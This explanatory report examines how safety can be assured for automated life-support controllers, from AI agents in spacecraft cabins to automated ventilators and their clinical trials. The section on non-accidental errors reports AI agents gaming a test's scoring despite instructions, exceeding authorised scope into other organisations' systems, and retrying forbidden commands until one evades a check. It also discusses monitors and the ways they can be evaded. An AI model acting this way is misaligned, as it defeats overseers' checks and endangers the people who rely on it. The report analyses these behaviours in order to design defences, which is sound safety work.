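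The comparison with people has limits, some of which Bellay and colleagues describe. A small change in wording can produce a large change in a model's behaviour, whereas safety engineers rely on small causes having small effects. An agent also reads its own earlier output, so it may reject a forbidden action, rephrase it, and eventually accept it. A hospital that asks for a second opinion gets a different person, but two copies of one language model tend to share mistakes, which weakens one of their proposals, a critic agent that watches the planner. The paper suggests directions for research and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much these measures would reduce accidents.

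### Runtime contracts

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, by Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), makes a similar argument and proposes a runtime contract, a set of conditions that the software around an agent enforces while the agent works. The preventive half covers permissions, isolation from other systems and monitors that block dangerous actions. The other half requires evidence, so the agent cannot declare a task finished until independent checks confirm the result.

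Ng and colleagues call evidence hard if a fixed procedure can check it without relying on the agent's own account. For a bed change in the cabin, the agent's statement "I have switched to the fresh bed" is soft evidence, while readings from position switches on four valves and a falling carbon dioxide reading at the new bed's outlet are hard evidence. The surrounding software also keeps a log in which each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry invalidates every later one.

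The paper supports the proposal with a review of 52 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and language models between March 2016 and January 2026. By its assessment, suitable controls outside the model could have fully prevented 40 of them and reduced the harm in 11. It attributes the remaining incident mainly to the system's internal goals. The paper also reviews 12 agent systems and finds that only two had a documented check of this kind before accepting finished work. One of those two was a benchmark rather than a product.

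The figure of 40 is weaker than it looks because Ng and colleagues were judging what would have happened with controls that did not exist, knew how each incident had turned out, and were arguing for those controls. They present the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof about each case. The incidents also come largely from chatbots and office or programming software. The second finding does not depend on hindsight, though, and it suggests that many developers collect evidence of what their agents did but do not require it.

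Evidence collected after an action is less useful in life support. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot undo a destructive action, which only a prior permission or barrier can stop. If a bed change fails, refusing to record it as complete does not restore air cleaning, so missing evidence must trigger the backup within the time to harm.

They also show formally that if each monitor watches different events, running the monitors together enforces all of their rules. When monitors share events, checking the combination can become much harder. Monitors in a cabin would share many events, because one power supply feeds the scrubber, the fans and the heaters. The separate spacecraft filters that Dunlap and colleagues tested had a similar problem.

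### Harms nobody specified

The main objection to both proposals is that external limits cover only the harms that somebody wrote down. No permission system would stop an agent from running a noisy fan beside an exhausted crew member every night unless someone had thought to protect crew sleep. A person in charge of the cabin would probably notice the problem. On this view, an agent needs good judgement of its own, which has to come from its training.

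Ng and colleagues reply that a contract governs effects, so even an open-ended task becomes checkable when the agent does something with consequences. They leave tasks with no checkable standard outside the contract and would require a person to approve any action that cannot safely be repeated. Human approval works in an office, but on the way to Mars there may be nobody available to give it when the crew is asleep and an answer from Earth is 44 minutes away.

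External limits are still necessary despite this objection, since an agent with excellent judgement can still receive a false reading. But the objection does affect where a language model is most useful. A model trained on a wide range of text might connect three headaches, a moved storage bag and a quiet vent when every sensor reads normal. As an adviser, it could raise the alarm without any control over the valves. A false alarm would take the crew a few minutes to check with a portable monitor, but they would start ignoring the alarms if too many were false.

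### When errors are not accidental

Most safeguards in this field are designed on the assumption that dangerous commands are accidents, unrelated to the gaps in the checks. Under that assumption, if one command in a thousand is dangerous and a check misses 1 per cent of those, one command in 100,000 is a dangerous one that gets through.

An agent pursuing a goal may keep trying new versions of a forbidden command until one passes, even if it has no hostile intent. If each version has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 3 per cent after three attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 300.

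Training can have the same effect before the agent runs. The 2004 controller beat the expert's design by finding useful quirks in BioSim. If designers rewarded a cabin agent for saving energy while one sensor read below 3 mmHg, the agent might learn to blow clean air past that sensor without cleaning the air in the rest of the cabin. A badly placed sensor can mislead any controller, but this agent would have learned to rely on the misleading reading. Ng and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring of one programming task in all 21 runs. Across the wider set of tasks, it did so in about 30 per cent of runs, even with clear instructions not to.

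In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope and reached other organisations' computer systems. These were software agents, and nobody has shown the same behaviour in a life-support controller. But a designer who uses a similar model now needs evidence to assume that the agent's errors are independent of the gaps in its limits.

A mechanical link that keeps a vent shut while its cabin valve is open works whatever the agent is trying to do. A software limit is weaker if the agent can change the threshold, recalibrate the sensor, edit the log or drain the backup's power, so the agent should have no access to any of these. The monitoring software around the agent should also count blocked commands. One blocked command may be a mistake, but after three attempts at the same forbidden result, the monitoring software should hand control of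 the air plant to the backup and wake the crew.

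## What testing, simulation and proof can show

A cabin agent might run for a year without its monitors blocking any commands. Before engineers trust it with a crew, they need to know how much evidence of safety that record provides, and what simulation and mathematical proof can add.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent has a constant rate λ of dangerous failures per hour. The chance that it gets through n hours without one is e^(−λn), so a long clean run is unlikely if λ is high. Testers usually rule out any rate that would have given the clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, which means λn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. After n failure-free hours, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

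λ ≤ 3/n

A year of testing without a dangerous failure covers 8,766 hours, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 2,900 hours. At that rate, a crew on a three-year Mars mission could expect nine dangerous failures.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95 per cent confidence in such a bound means only that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It is easy to misread this as a 95 per cent chance that the system is good enough.

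The best-known target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even if a system met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating the target takes three billion failure-free hours, which is roughly 340,000 years on one unit or 34 years on 10,000 units. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

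The calculation also assumes that neither the conditions nor the system changes. A year of tests with four people aboard does not count towards a claim about a crew of seven. Strictly, the count also starts again after every bug fix, because the fix may have introduced a worse fault than the one it removed.

Low failure rates are easier to demonstrate by testing for cars than for spacecraft air plants, because many identical cars can be on the road at once, while only one or two air plants of a given design exist. Strigini (2021) cites a RAND calculation that 275 million miles without a death would give 95 per cent confidence in a rate of about one death per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a large fleet could do it much sooner.

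### Why more testing does not close the gap

Extrapolating from how much a program improves as its faults are fixed may not spare developers long tests. Butler and Finelli tried this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using data on a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent as testers removed six bugs. Assuming that the trend would continue perfectly, they calculated that the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

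Common faults show up early in testing, so the ones that remain are mostly rare. In data from a military command system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

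Their most striking result concerns a system about which an observer knows nothing except that it has run for t hours without failing. They take a Bayesian approach, which treats the unknown failure rate as something with its own probability distribution and updates that distribution as evidence arrives. The chance of surviving a further h hours is then

t/(t + h)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. It must run for a billion hours without a failure before it has an even chance of lasting a billion more.

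Butler and Finelli found one exception, which matters for a cabin. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but a slower system handles far fewer in its working life, so testers can run through them faster than real time. If a program receives one input a minute and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting the same target takes about 1,900 years of testing. At one input an hour, it takes 32 years. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside, noting that slower programs usually do more work on each input and that something has to check every answer. Today, 1,000 computers could do the 1,900 years of work in about two years. A cabin agent that decides once a minute may therefore be practical to test this way, but its decisions depend on hours of earlier events, so each test would have to include a realistic history, and all the tests would run in a simulator.

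Engineers can instead add a separate backup plant, so that the agent itself can be less reliable. Suppose they will accept a one in 1,000 chance that the agent kills the crew during the three-year mission. Without a backup, demonstrating this by the rule of three takes 79 million failure-free hours, or 9,000 years. With a backup that fails no more than once in 1,000 takeovers, the agent may fail dangerously once per mission on average. Demonstrating the agent's rate then takes 79,000 failure-free hours, or about 11 months on ten plants. Demonstrating the backup's rate takes 3,000 successful test takeovers, or about six months at an hour and a half each. These figures hold only if whatever disables the agent does not also disable the backup.

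Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems that do not depend on extremely reliable software. They cite a British nuclear guideline that caps the reliability that can be claimed for safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands, however good the software appears.

### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers testing a life-critical system already know how they designed it, which parts they have verified and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate before the test. Zhao and colleagues warn that people who have to supply this distribution end up adding assumptions they can't justify. When tests produce few or no failures to correct those assumptions, the assumptions can determine the result.

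Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor might say only "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below our engineering goal". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the most pessimistic result. Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the engineering goal and p the failure rate that the assessor wants to claim, with p higher than ε. The worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. For 95 per cent confidence after a test with no failures, the hours needed are then

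n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε)

The figures below assume an engineering goal ten times better than the claim.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Hours to claim one failure in 10,000 hours | Years on one unit to claim one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three, no prior | 30,000 | 340,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 | 370,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 | 200,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 95,000 |
| 94% | 2,100 | 24,000 |

For the modest claim, 90 per cent prior confidence cuts the test from more than three years to less than one, a useful saving for a cabin agent with a backup. For the billion-hour claim, the test remains impractical even with 94 per cent prior confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that relatively high prior confidence could make testing self-driving cars feasible. On these figures, that is true for demanding targets only when the prior already provides almost all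 of the required 95 per cent confidence.

The prior also needs support, which Zhao and colleagues suggest could come from verifying simple safety subsystems, from simulation and from the record of similar projects. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Justifying 90 per cent from such a record would take eight earlier agents, all similar to the new one and all known to have met the goal, and life support has far fewer.

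The method's guarantee holds only for the evidence and statistical model that the assessor supplies. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that allows or blocks a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one, but a crude log might record only that it failed. An assessor who ignores the difference would conclude that a modest amount of further failure-free operation restores confidence after one failure. Salako and Muhammad found that when the two types of failure are distinguished, no amount restores it in the worst case. Recovery became possible if the assessor could show that each type had at least some tiny minimum probability, but in one extreme example it took about ten trillion further decisions, a thousand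 times more than the cruder analysis required. For a crude log, they recommend analysing every possible split between the two types of failure and using the most pessimistic result.

Tests may also depend on one another. A cabin agent that behaves well at noon will probably behave well at 12:01, so those two minutes are hardly separate tests. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that when an assessor has some doubt that tests are independent, and the software can't be assumed free of faults, confidence may rise at first and then fall as the run without failures continues, because a very long run of successes starts to look like a stretch of easy conditions. In some cases a few failures let confidence grow again, presumably because they show that the tests were not all easy.

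### Simulation, fault injection and the search for rare failures

A simulator can run the agent through a three-year mission in hours and test failures that would kill a real crew. Engineers can also use it for fault injection, deliberately causing faults to see how the system responds. For the cabin, they might make the carbon dioxide sensor drift low, jam a valve halfway through a sorbent bed change, delay every message by ten seconds, or cut the power while the whole crew is asleep.

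Fault injection shows whether a safeguard works against the faults that engineers chose. If the agent handles all 25 injected faults, it could still mishandle up to about 11 per cent of such faults, at 95 per cent confidence. This estimate assumes that the 25 were a fair sample of the faults that will happen in space.

Random simulation wastes most of its time on uneventful days, so engineers steer it towards trouble. Suppose that, on any mission, the main plant has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping and the sensor a one in 100 chance of having drifted low. The crew is in danger only if both happen. Ordinary simulation would produce this combination once in 100,000 missions. With importance sampling, engineers raise both chances to one in two, and then give each harmful result a weight to undo the distortion:

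(0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.00004

If 200 of 1,000 simulated missions end in harm, the estimated risk is 0.2 × 0.00004, or eight in a million. Ordinary simulation would need an average of 125,000 missions to produce one that ends in harm.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used this approach on a simulated self-driving car. They trained models of the other drivers on recordings of motorway traffic, and an algorithm repeatedly shifted the simulation towards behaviour that nearly caused collisions. They estimated the car's risk 2 to 20 times faster than with random simulation. But Salako and Muhammad point out that methods like this typically need validated simulation models or detailed data. If the cabin's sensor drifts on one mission in 20, the true risk is five times the estimate, and extra runs would not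 reveal the error. The search can also miss kinds of failure it never steers towards.

Developers of agents built on language models increasingly have other models write the tests. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) evaluated 1,800 generated test scenarios for business agents in banking, insurance, financial technology and healthcare against 125 regulatory requirements and 25 injected faults. Scenarios that a model wrote from a formal description of the industry's rules covered 48.3 per cent of the requirements, compared with 33.1 per cent for scenarios built around imagined users, the usual commercial method. The rule-based scenarios' advantage over those produced by just asking a model for tests was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even the best method missed more than half of the written requirements,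 which suggests that generated tests would also miss many hazards nobody has documented.

Mistakes in the simulator itself are harder to find. If it assumes that cabin air mixes perfectly, even a million simulated missions without a failure can't show whether someone sleeping in a badly ventilated corner would be safe. A fault reached orbit on the EO-1 satellite because the test rig had no transceiver.

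A realistic test can still mislead if it covers the wrong mix of conditions. Suppose an agent fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours with four people aboard and once in 100 hours with seven. Engineers who tested it for 300,000 hours with only four aboard would probably see a handful of failures at most, and could conclude that it was very reliable. If visitors then raise the number aboard to seven for 5 per cent of the time, the agent fails about once in 2,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. Zhao and colleagues have since extended conservative inference to cases where the assessor has grounds to believe that the new environment is less demanding than the old one, but this does not cover a cabin with visitors, which is more demanding.

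### Proving properties of a neural network

Proof can cover every input in a stated range, including those that tests might miss. For a neural network, the engineer supplies a property and an input region. In the cabin, the property might be "the network commands at least 0.2 kg of removal an hour" and the region might be "every pressure reading from 2.8 to 3.2 mmHg". A program called a solver proves that the property holds throughout the region, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

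A tiny network is enough to show how this works. Many networks consist of units that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. Suppose the removal rate for a reading p is

u = 0.4 × max(0, p − 2) − 0.2 × max(0, p − 2.5)

Over the whole region, the first term is at least 0.32 and the second subtracts at most 0.14, so u is at least 0.18. This bound is below 0.2 only because it combines the first term at 2.8 mmHg with the second at 3.2 mmHg. The solver can split the region at 3.0 mmHg and bound each half separately. In the lower half, u is at least 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22, and in the upper half it is at least 0.40 − 0.14 = 0.26. The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many readings in the region.

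Each unit can be on or off, so every added unit doubles the number of combinations. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰, and a solver can succeed only by ruling out nearly all of them in large groups.

The method became well known through its use on networks of that size. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that advises the aircraft whether and how sharply to turn. An early version relied on a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 units, to replace it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks in *Reluplex*. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The solver also found an input for which a network violated another property, and it ran out of time on some queries.

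Each of these proofs covers one piece of advice at one moment, but safety depends on the whole encounter, as the aircraft turns and the network advises it again. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed entire encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Even with generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly and an intruder that flew straight, they found cases in which the networks steered the aircraft into a collision. The earlier proofs remained correct, but the properties they established were too weak to rule out these collisions. A proof can also fail because of a computer's rounding errors, which Jia and Rinard have shown can make a network misbehave on inputs for which a solver has declared it safe.

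Solvers have improved a great deal since 2017. The 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition between them, still included the ACAS Xu networks, alongside image classifiers with millions of weights. For the larger networks, the property checked is usually that very small changes to a particular picture do not change its label, which is much narrower than the safety of a mission. Tuan and Sanyal observe that such methods address individual networks rather than an agent's behaviour over many steps. They also observe that the standard tools for checking multi-step behaviour need a precise model of how each step leads to the next, which language-model agents lack.

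Proof is limited by missing specifications as well as by size. Alves and colleagues argue that engineers often use machine learning precisely because they can't write the desired behaviour as explicit logic. In those cases, there is no full specification to prove the system against. A cabin's designers could prove that a small network always commands enough removal near the limit, but they could not prove that a language model will recognise an unfamiliar emergency, because nobody can express "unfamiliar emergency" as a range of inputs.

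Proof works better for the simple components around the agent. Littlewood and Strigini thought it might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood programs, though they judged in 1993 that no such programs yet existed. That judgement is now out of date, because in 2009 researchers proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification requires. Their other reservation, that a proof applies to a description of a system and its surroundings, still holds. Even a perfectly verified monitor will fail if a bag blocks the vent and the description did not allow for that.

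### From replay to real authority

Since neither tests nor proofs settle the matter beforehand, developers usually increase an agent's authority in stages.

| Stage | Who controls the plant | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Nobody, the events are over | Crashes, late answers, obvious mistakes | How the plant would have responded to the agent |
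| Shadow mode on live data | The existing controller or the crew | False alarms, unexpected inputs, disagreements with the controller | The results of the agent's own choices |
| Supervised use | The agent, with a person ready to take over | Real effects in ordinary conditions | Whether harm would have followed without the person |
| Wider authority | The agent | Performance over long periods | Very rare failures |

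Shadow mode finds many faults without putting anyone at risk. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank, where it checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. If the agent had been live, the bank would have been legally responsible for both misses.

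In that job, an error is visible as soon as somebody checks the list. Controlling a cabin is different because each command changes the conditions for the next. Suppose the existing controller removes 0.173 kg of carbon dioxide an hour and holds its pressure at 2 mmHg, while the agent in shadow mode recommends removing 0.16 kg. The difference looks harmless every hour because the controller keeps resetting the conditions. With the agent in charge, removing 0.16 kg an hour would raise the pressure by about 1.3 mmHg in a day. Shadow mode cannot show whether the agent would notice the rise and correct it, because the cabin never reaches the states that the agent's commands would have produced.

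Supervised use, which includes trials of automated ventilators with clinicians at the bedside, has a related gap. If a person takes over and nothing bad happens, the takeover may have prevented an accident or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that assessors must then work out what would have happened without the takeover, usually by simulation, and that the result depends on their model. They describe researchers who reconstructed what a self-driving car would have done on public roads if its safety driver had not intervened, including how other drivers might have reacted. For similar reasons, Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on a falling rate of human takeovers. Supervisors also intervene less as they grow more trusting.

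Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose using the record from each stage to justify the scale of the next, while keeping the risk acceptable throughout. Going slowly does not reduce the danger by itself. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an agent that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50 per cent chance of reaching 2,000, whether it gets there in one stage or ten. A developer who extends an agent's authority only because nothing has gone wrong yet is therefore testing it at its passengers' risk. Stages reduce harm only if they expose fewer people early on, keep someone ready to take over, or produce warning signs that the developer acts on before anyone is hurt.

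Tuan and Sanyal define four levels of authority for business agents. An agent first suggests actions, then plans them for approval, then acts within limits and asks when unsure, and finally works alone and reports afterwards. They propose, as a design rule rather than a finding, that each successive level should require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark.

### Agents that change after testing

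An agent built on a language model may take different steps on every attempt, so passing a scenario once proves little. By the rule of three, showing that it fails a scenario less than once in 100 attempts takes 300 attempts without a failure.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, about 80 per cent of them from 2025 and 2026. Of these, 105 mainly concerned behaviour, such as whether an agent completes its tasks properly. Only 14 mainly concerned whether the evidence stays valid over time, as the agent accumulates memories, receives updates and works in changing conditions. Long missions most need evidence on this second question. The survey counted papers without judging their quality, one person did the screening, and the choice of search terms affected the results, but the search alone is unlikely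 to explain such a large gap.

Researchers have developed ways to carry some confidence over from an old version of a system to an updated one, provided there are good reasons to believe that the update was an improvement. Without such reasons, Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant updates. If a supplier retrained its model every month, a single cabin would run each version for at most about 730 hours, enough to support a bound of one dangerous failure in 240 hours.

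## Automated ventilators: how they work and what trials found

Ventilators, like cars, are used in large numbers, so evidence about them builds up much faster than evidence about a spacecraft's air system. Hospitals can also randomly assign patients to automatic or manual control, which is impossible with a single spacecraft cabin.

In physiologic closed-loop control, a device takes measurements from the patient and uses them to adjust treatment by itself. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from a ventilator that only keeps its own oxygen mixture at the level a doctor has set. As early as 1953, researchers fitted an iron lung with a controller that adjusted its pressure to hold the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath at a target. An international standard now covers such controllers, and several are on sale.

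### How INTELLiVENT-ASV works

INTELLiVENT-ASV, made by the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, is among the most automated of these ventilators. It has two controllers, one for removing carbon dioxide and one for supplying oxygen.

Carbon dioxide in the blood follows a simple rule once it has settled:

pressure in mmHg = 0.86 × carbon dioxide produced (ml/min) / fresh gas reaching the working parts of the lungs (l/min)

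A patient who produces 200 ml of carbon dioxide a minute and receives 4.3 litres of fresh gas a minute has a carbon dioxide pressure of about 40 mmHg. If the pressure rises to 50, the ventilator must deliver a quarter more fresh gas to bring it back to 40.

The ventilator can't continuously measure the pressure of carbon dioxide in the blood, so it measures it at the end of each breath out. According to Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024), the arterial pressure is normally 2 to 5 mmHg higher. The controller uses the second-highest reading from eight breaths to get closer to the arterial value. It then raises or lowers the total volume breathed per minute, between 70 and 200 per cent of a standard amount for the patient's size. An older part of the software divides that total into a breath size and a breathing rate, choosing the combination that takes the least work.

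When patients start to breathe for themselves, the controller responds to their breathing rate instead. It makes this switch after five spontaneous breaths in a row, provided that carbon dioxide is not too high, and switches back after five mechanical ones. If the software calculates an ideal rate of 15 breaths a minute, for example, it accepts anything from 17 to 25 at the standard volume. Faster breathing suggests that the patient is tiring, so the ventilator gives more help. When breathing is slower, it gives less.

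The oxygen controller relies on a sensor, usually clipped to a finger, that estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin carrying oxygen. The controller adjusts the concentration of oxygen in the gas and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. It can raise the oxygen concentration by a tenth of its current value every 30 seconds but lowers it by only a twentieth every minute. Going from 40 to 100 per cent oxygen therefore takes five minutes, and returning to 40 takes 18. The increase is too slow for an emergency, so the ventilator goes straight to 100 per cent if saturation falls critically low.

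Staff choose the targets. For a patient with no special condition, The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of the largest trial of the device, lists targets of 35 to 45 mmHg for exhaled carbon dioxide and 92 to 96 per cent for oxygen saturation. For patients with long-standing high carbon dioxide, the carbon dioxide target is 45 to 55 mmHg. Staff can shift the targets, cap the pressure, or control the breathing volume, oxygen or pressure by hand while leaving the rest automatic.

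The ventilator can also wean patients by gradually giving them less help. When staff switch this function on, the ventilator accepts up to 5 mmHg more carbon dioxide and reduces the volume target by at most one percentage point per breath, down to 70 per cent. If staff also allow automatic breathing trials, the ventilator waits until the patient has met a list of conditions for 30 minutes and then cuts support to a minimum. By default, it starts these trials only between 8 am and 8 pm. If the patient breathes too fast or otherwise struggles for longer than a set time, the ventilator ends the trial and restores the earlier support. A doctor still decides when to remove the breathing tube.

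### When a reading is unreliable

When INTELLiVENT-ASV loses a sensor, it keeps the breaths coming but stops adjusting the settings that depend on the missing reading.

| Problem | What the ventilator does | What staff must cover |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable carbon dioxide reading for 30 seconds | Sounds an alarm and holds the last volume target, or raises it to 100 per cent if it was lower | Changes in how much breathing the patient needs |
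| No reliable saturation reading for 30 seconds | Sounds an alarm and stops adjusting oxygen and pressure | Falling oxygen, because the automatic jump to 100 per cent no longer works |
| A steady reading that is wrong | Carries on adjusting | Noticing the error, usually from a blood sample |

The carbon dioxide fallback is conservative, like the cabin's fixed timetable, which assumes the largest possible crew. The oxygen fallback is not, because if the sensor comes off and the patient then deteriorates, the oxygen stays at the old setting until somebody responds to the alarm.

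Saturation sensors tend to fail in the sickest patients. Arnal, Garnero and colleagues followed 100 patients in a French hospital for a total of 392 days of ventilation (*Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*, 2013). Doctors turned off the automatic oxygen control for a day in seven patients because the readings were poor. Five of the seven were in shock, a state in which little blood reaches the fingers. Shock can therefore endanger the patient and disable part of the automation at the same time.

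Wrong readings that look normal are harder to deal with. *Reliability of SpO2 sensor signal readings* (Karjaghli and Paetzold, 2019) lists carbon monoxide poisoning as a cause of falsely normal or high saturation readings, and nail polish as a cause of falsely low ones. A falsely high reading could lead the controller to reduce oxygen for a patient who needs more. According to the manual, staff should not use automatic oxygen control if the sensor reading differs from a blood test result by more than five percentage points.

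Exhaled carbon dioxide can be misleading in the same way. In damaged lungs, some of the inhaled gas never meets flowing blood, so the exhaled carbon dioxide level falls further below the level in the blood. If the gap grows to 20 mmHg, a controller that holds the exhaled level at 40 mmHg leaves the blood level at 60 mmHg. In two of the French patients, a widening gap led to severe acidity of the blood, and doctors turned off the carbon dioxide controller for a day. Arnal and colleagues nevertheless report that "no safety issues occurred". That claim is defensible if it means that staff caught each problem in time, but it then describes the combined safety of the ventilator and its staff. The study's affiliations also included Hamilton Medical's research department.

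### The ACTiVE trial

The best evidence on whether the automation helps patients comes from the ACTiVE trial, reported in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026). Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland took part between October 2020 and June 2025. They enrolled adults who had started ventilation within the past hour and were likely to need it for at least a day. A computer randomly assigned each patient to INTELLiVENT-ASV or to conventional ventilation under a detailed protocol.

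The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days, out of the first 28, that a patient spent alive and off the ventilator. A patient who came off after eight days and survived would score about 20, and anyone who died within the 28 days scored zero. Scoring deaths as zero keeps a treatment from looking good when patients spend little time on a ventilator because they die quickly.

| Outcome | INTELLiVENT-ASV (602 patients) | Conventional (599 patients) |
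|---|---|---|
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe shortage of oxygen in the blood | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, mostly turning the patient face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The first three differences were small and could be due to chance. For ventilator-free days, the odds ratio was 0.91, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.06. This range includes 1, which would mean no difference.

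The last two look more encouraging, and severe excess of carbon dioxide was also less common with the automatic ventilator. But the researchers compared many outcomes, and each comparison added a chance of finding a difference that isn't real. With ten independent comparisons at the usual significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40 per cent. After the researchers corrected for this, neither oxygen shortages nor rescue treatments differed significantly. A reduction of five or six percentage points would still be valuable if another trial confirmed it.

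*Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*, by Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, reports that ventilation quality was clearly better with the automatic ventilator. Ventilation quality measures how much of the time breaths stayed within ranges thought to protect the lungs. Only 13 per cent of patients, roughly 156 people, had enough data. The researchers had planned to collect these data only at hospitals that could download them from the ventilators, so the patients were not a random sample. The result also covers only a day near the start of treatment.

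Another 313 patients are missing from all the results. Ventilation had to start before most families could be asked for consent, so the researchers sought it in writing afterwards, within 72 hours. They had to discard the data of patients for whom they did not get it, which removed 150 of the 752 patients assigned to the automatic ventilator and 163 of the 762 assigned to conventional care. It is reassuring that the two groups lost similar numbers, but the missing patients in one group may still have fared differently from those in the other. The groups differed by only about five deaths, so a modest imbalance in deaths among the missing patients could have changed the comparison.

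The trial also excluded people who had a body mass index over 40, had any of several lung and nerve diseases, or were being treated with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. It excluded patients whose saturation readings were known to be unreliable. Excluding them was right for their protection, but it means the trial gives little information about the sensor failures most likely to make the controller fail.

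Finally, ACTiVE compared automated ventilation with very good manual care, in which staff checked at least three times a day whether patients could do more of their own breathing. A commentary on the trial in NEJM Clinician cites an earlier pooled analysis in which automatic systems shortened ventilation, but most studies in that analysis were small or came from units with variable practices. Both findings could be true if automation helps most where manual care is inconsistent, but ACTiVE can't confirm this because it included no such units.

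### Does the trial establish safety?

The Bottom Line concludes that ACTiVE "establishes safety of automated closed-loop modes". Whether that is right depends on which of three claims it means.

ACTiVE did not detect a benefit in its main outcome. Its planners wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 ventilator-free days, and they expected a standard deviation of nine days. The usual formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

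n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 9² / 1.5² ≈ 565

Allowing for dropouts, this makes about 1,200 in total, so the trial was big enough to have probably found a benefit of that size.

The trial did not detect harm either, but it did not rule harm out. The hazard ratio for death within 28 days was 1.04, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.25. If 36.5 per cent of patients die under conventional care, that interval ranges from about four fewer deaths per hundred patients to about seven more. Few hospitals would call seven extra deaths per hundred safe. To claim that the two methods are equally safe, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable and then rule out anything larger. PubMed indexes ACTiVE as an equivalence trial, but the *ACTiVE statistical analysis plan* (2025) describes it as a superiority trial, designed to test whether automation was better.

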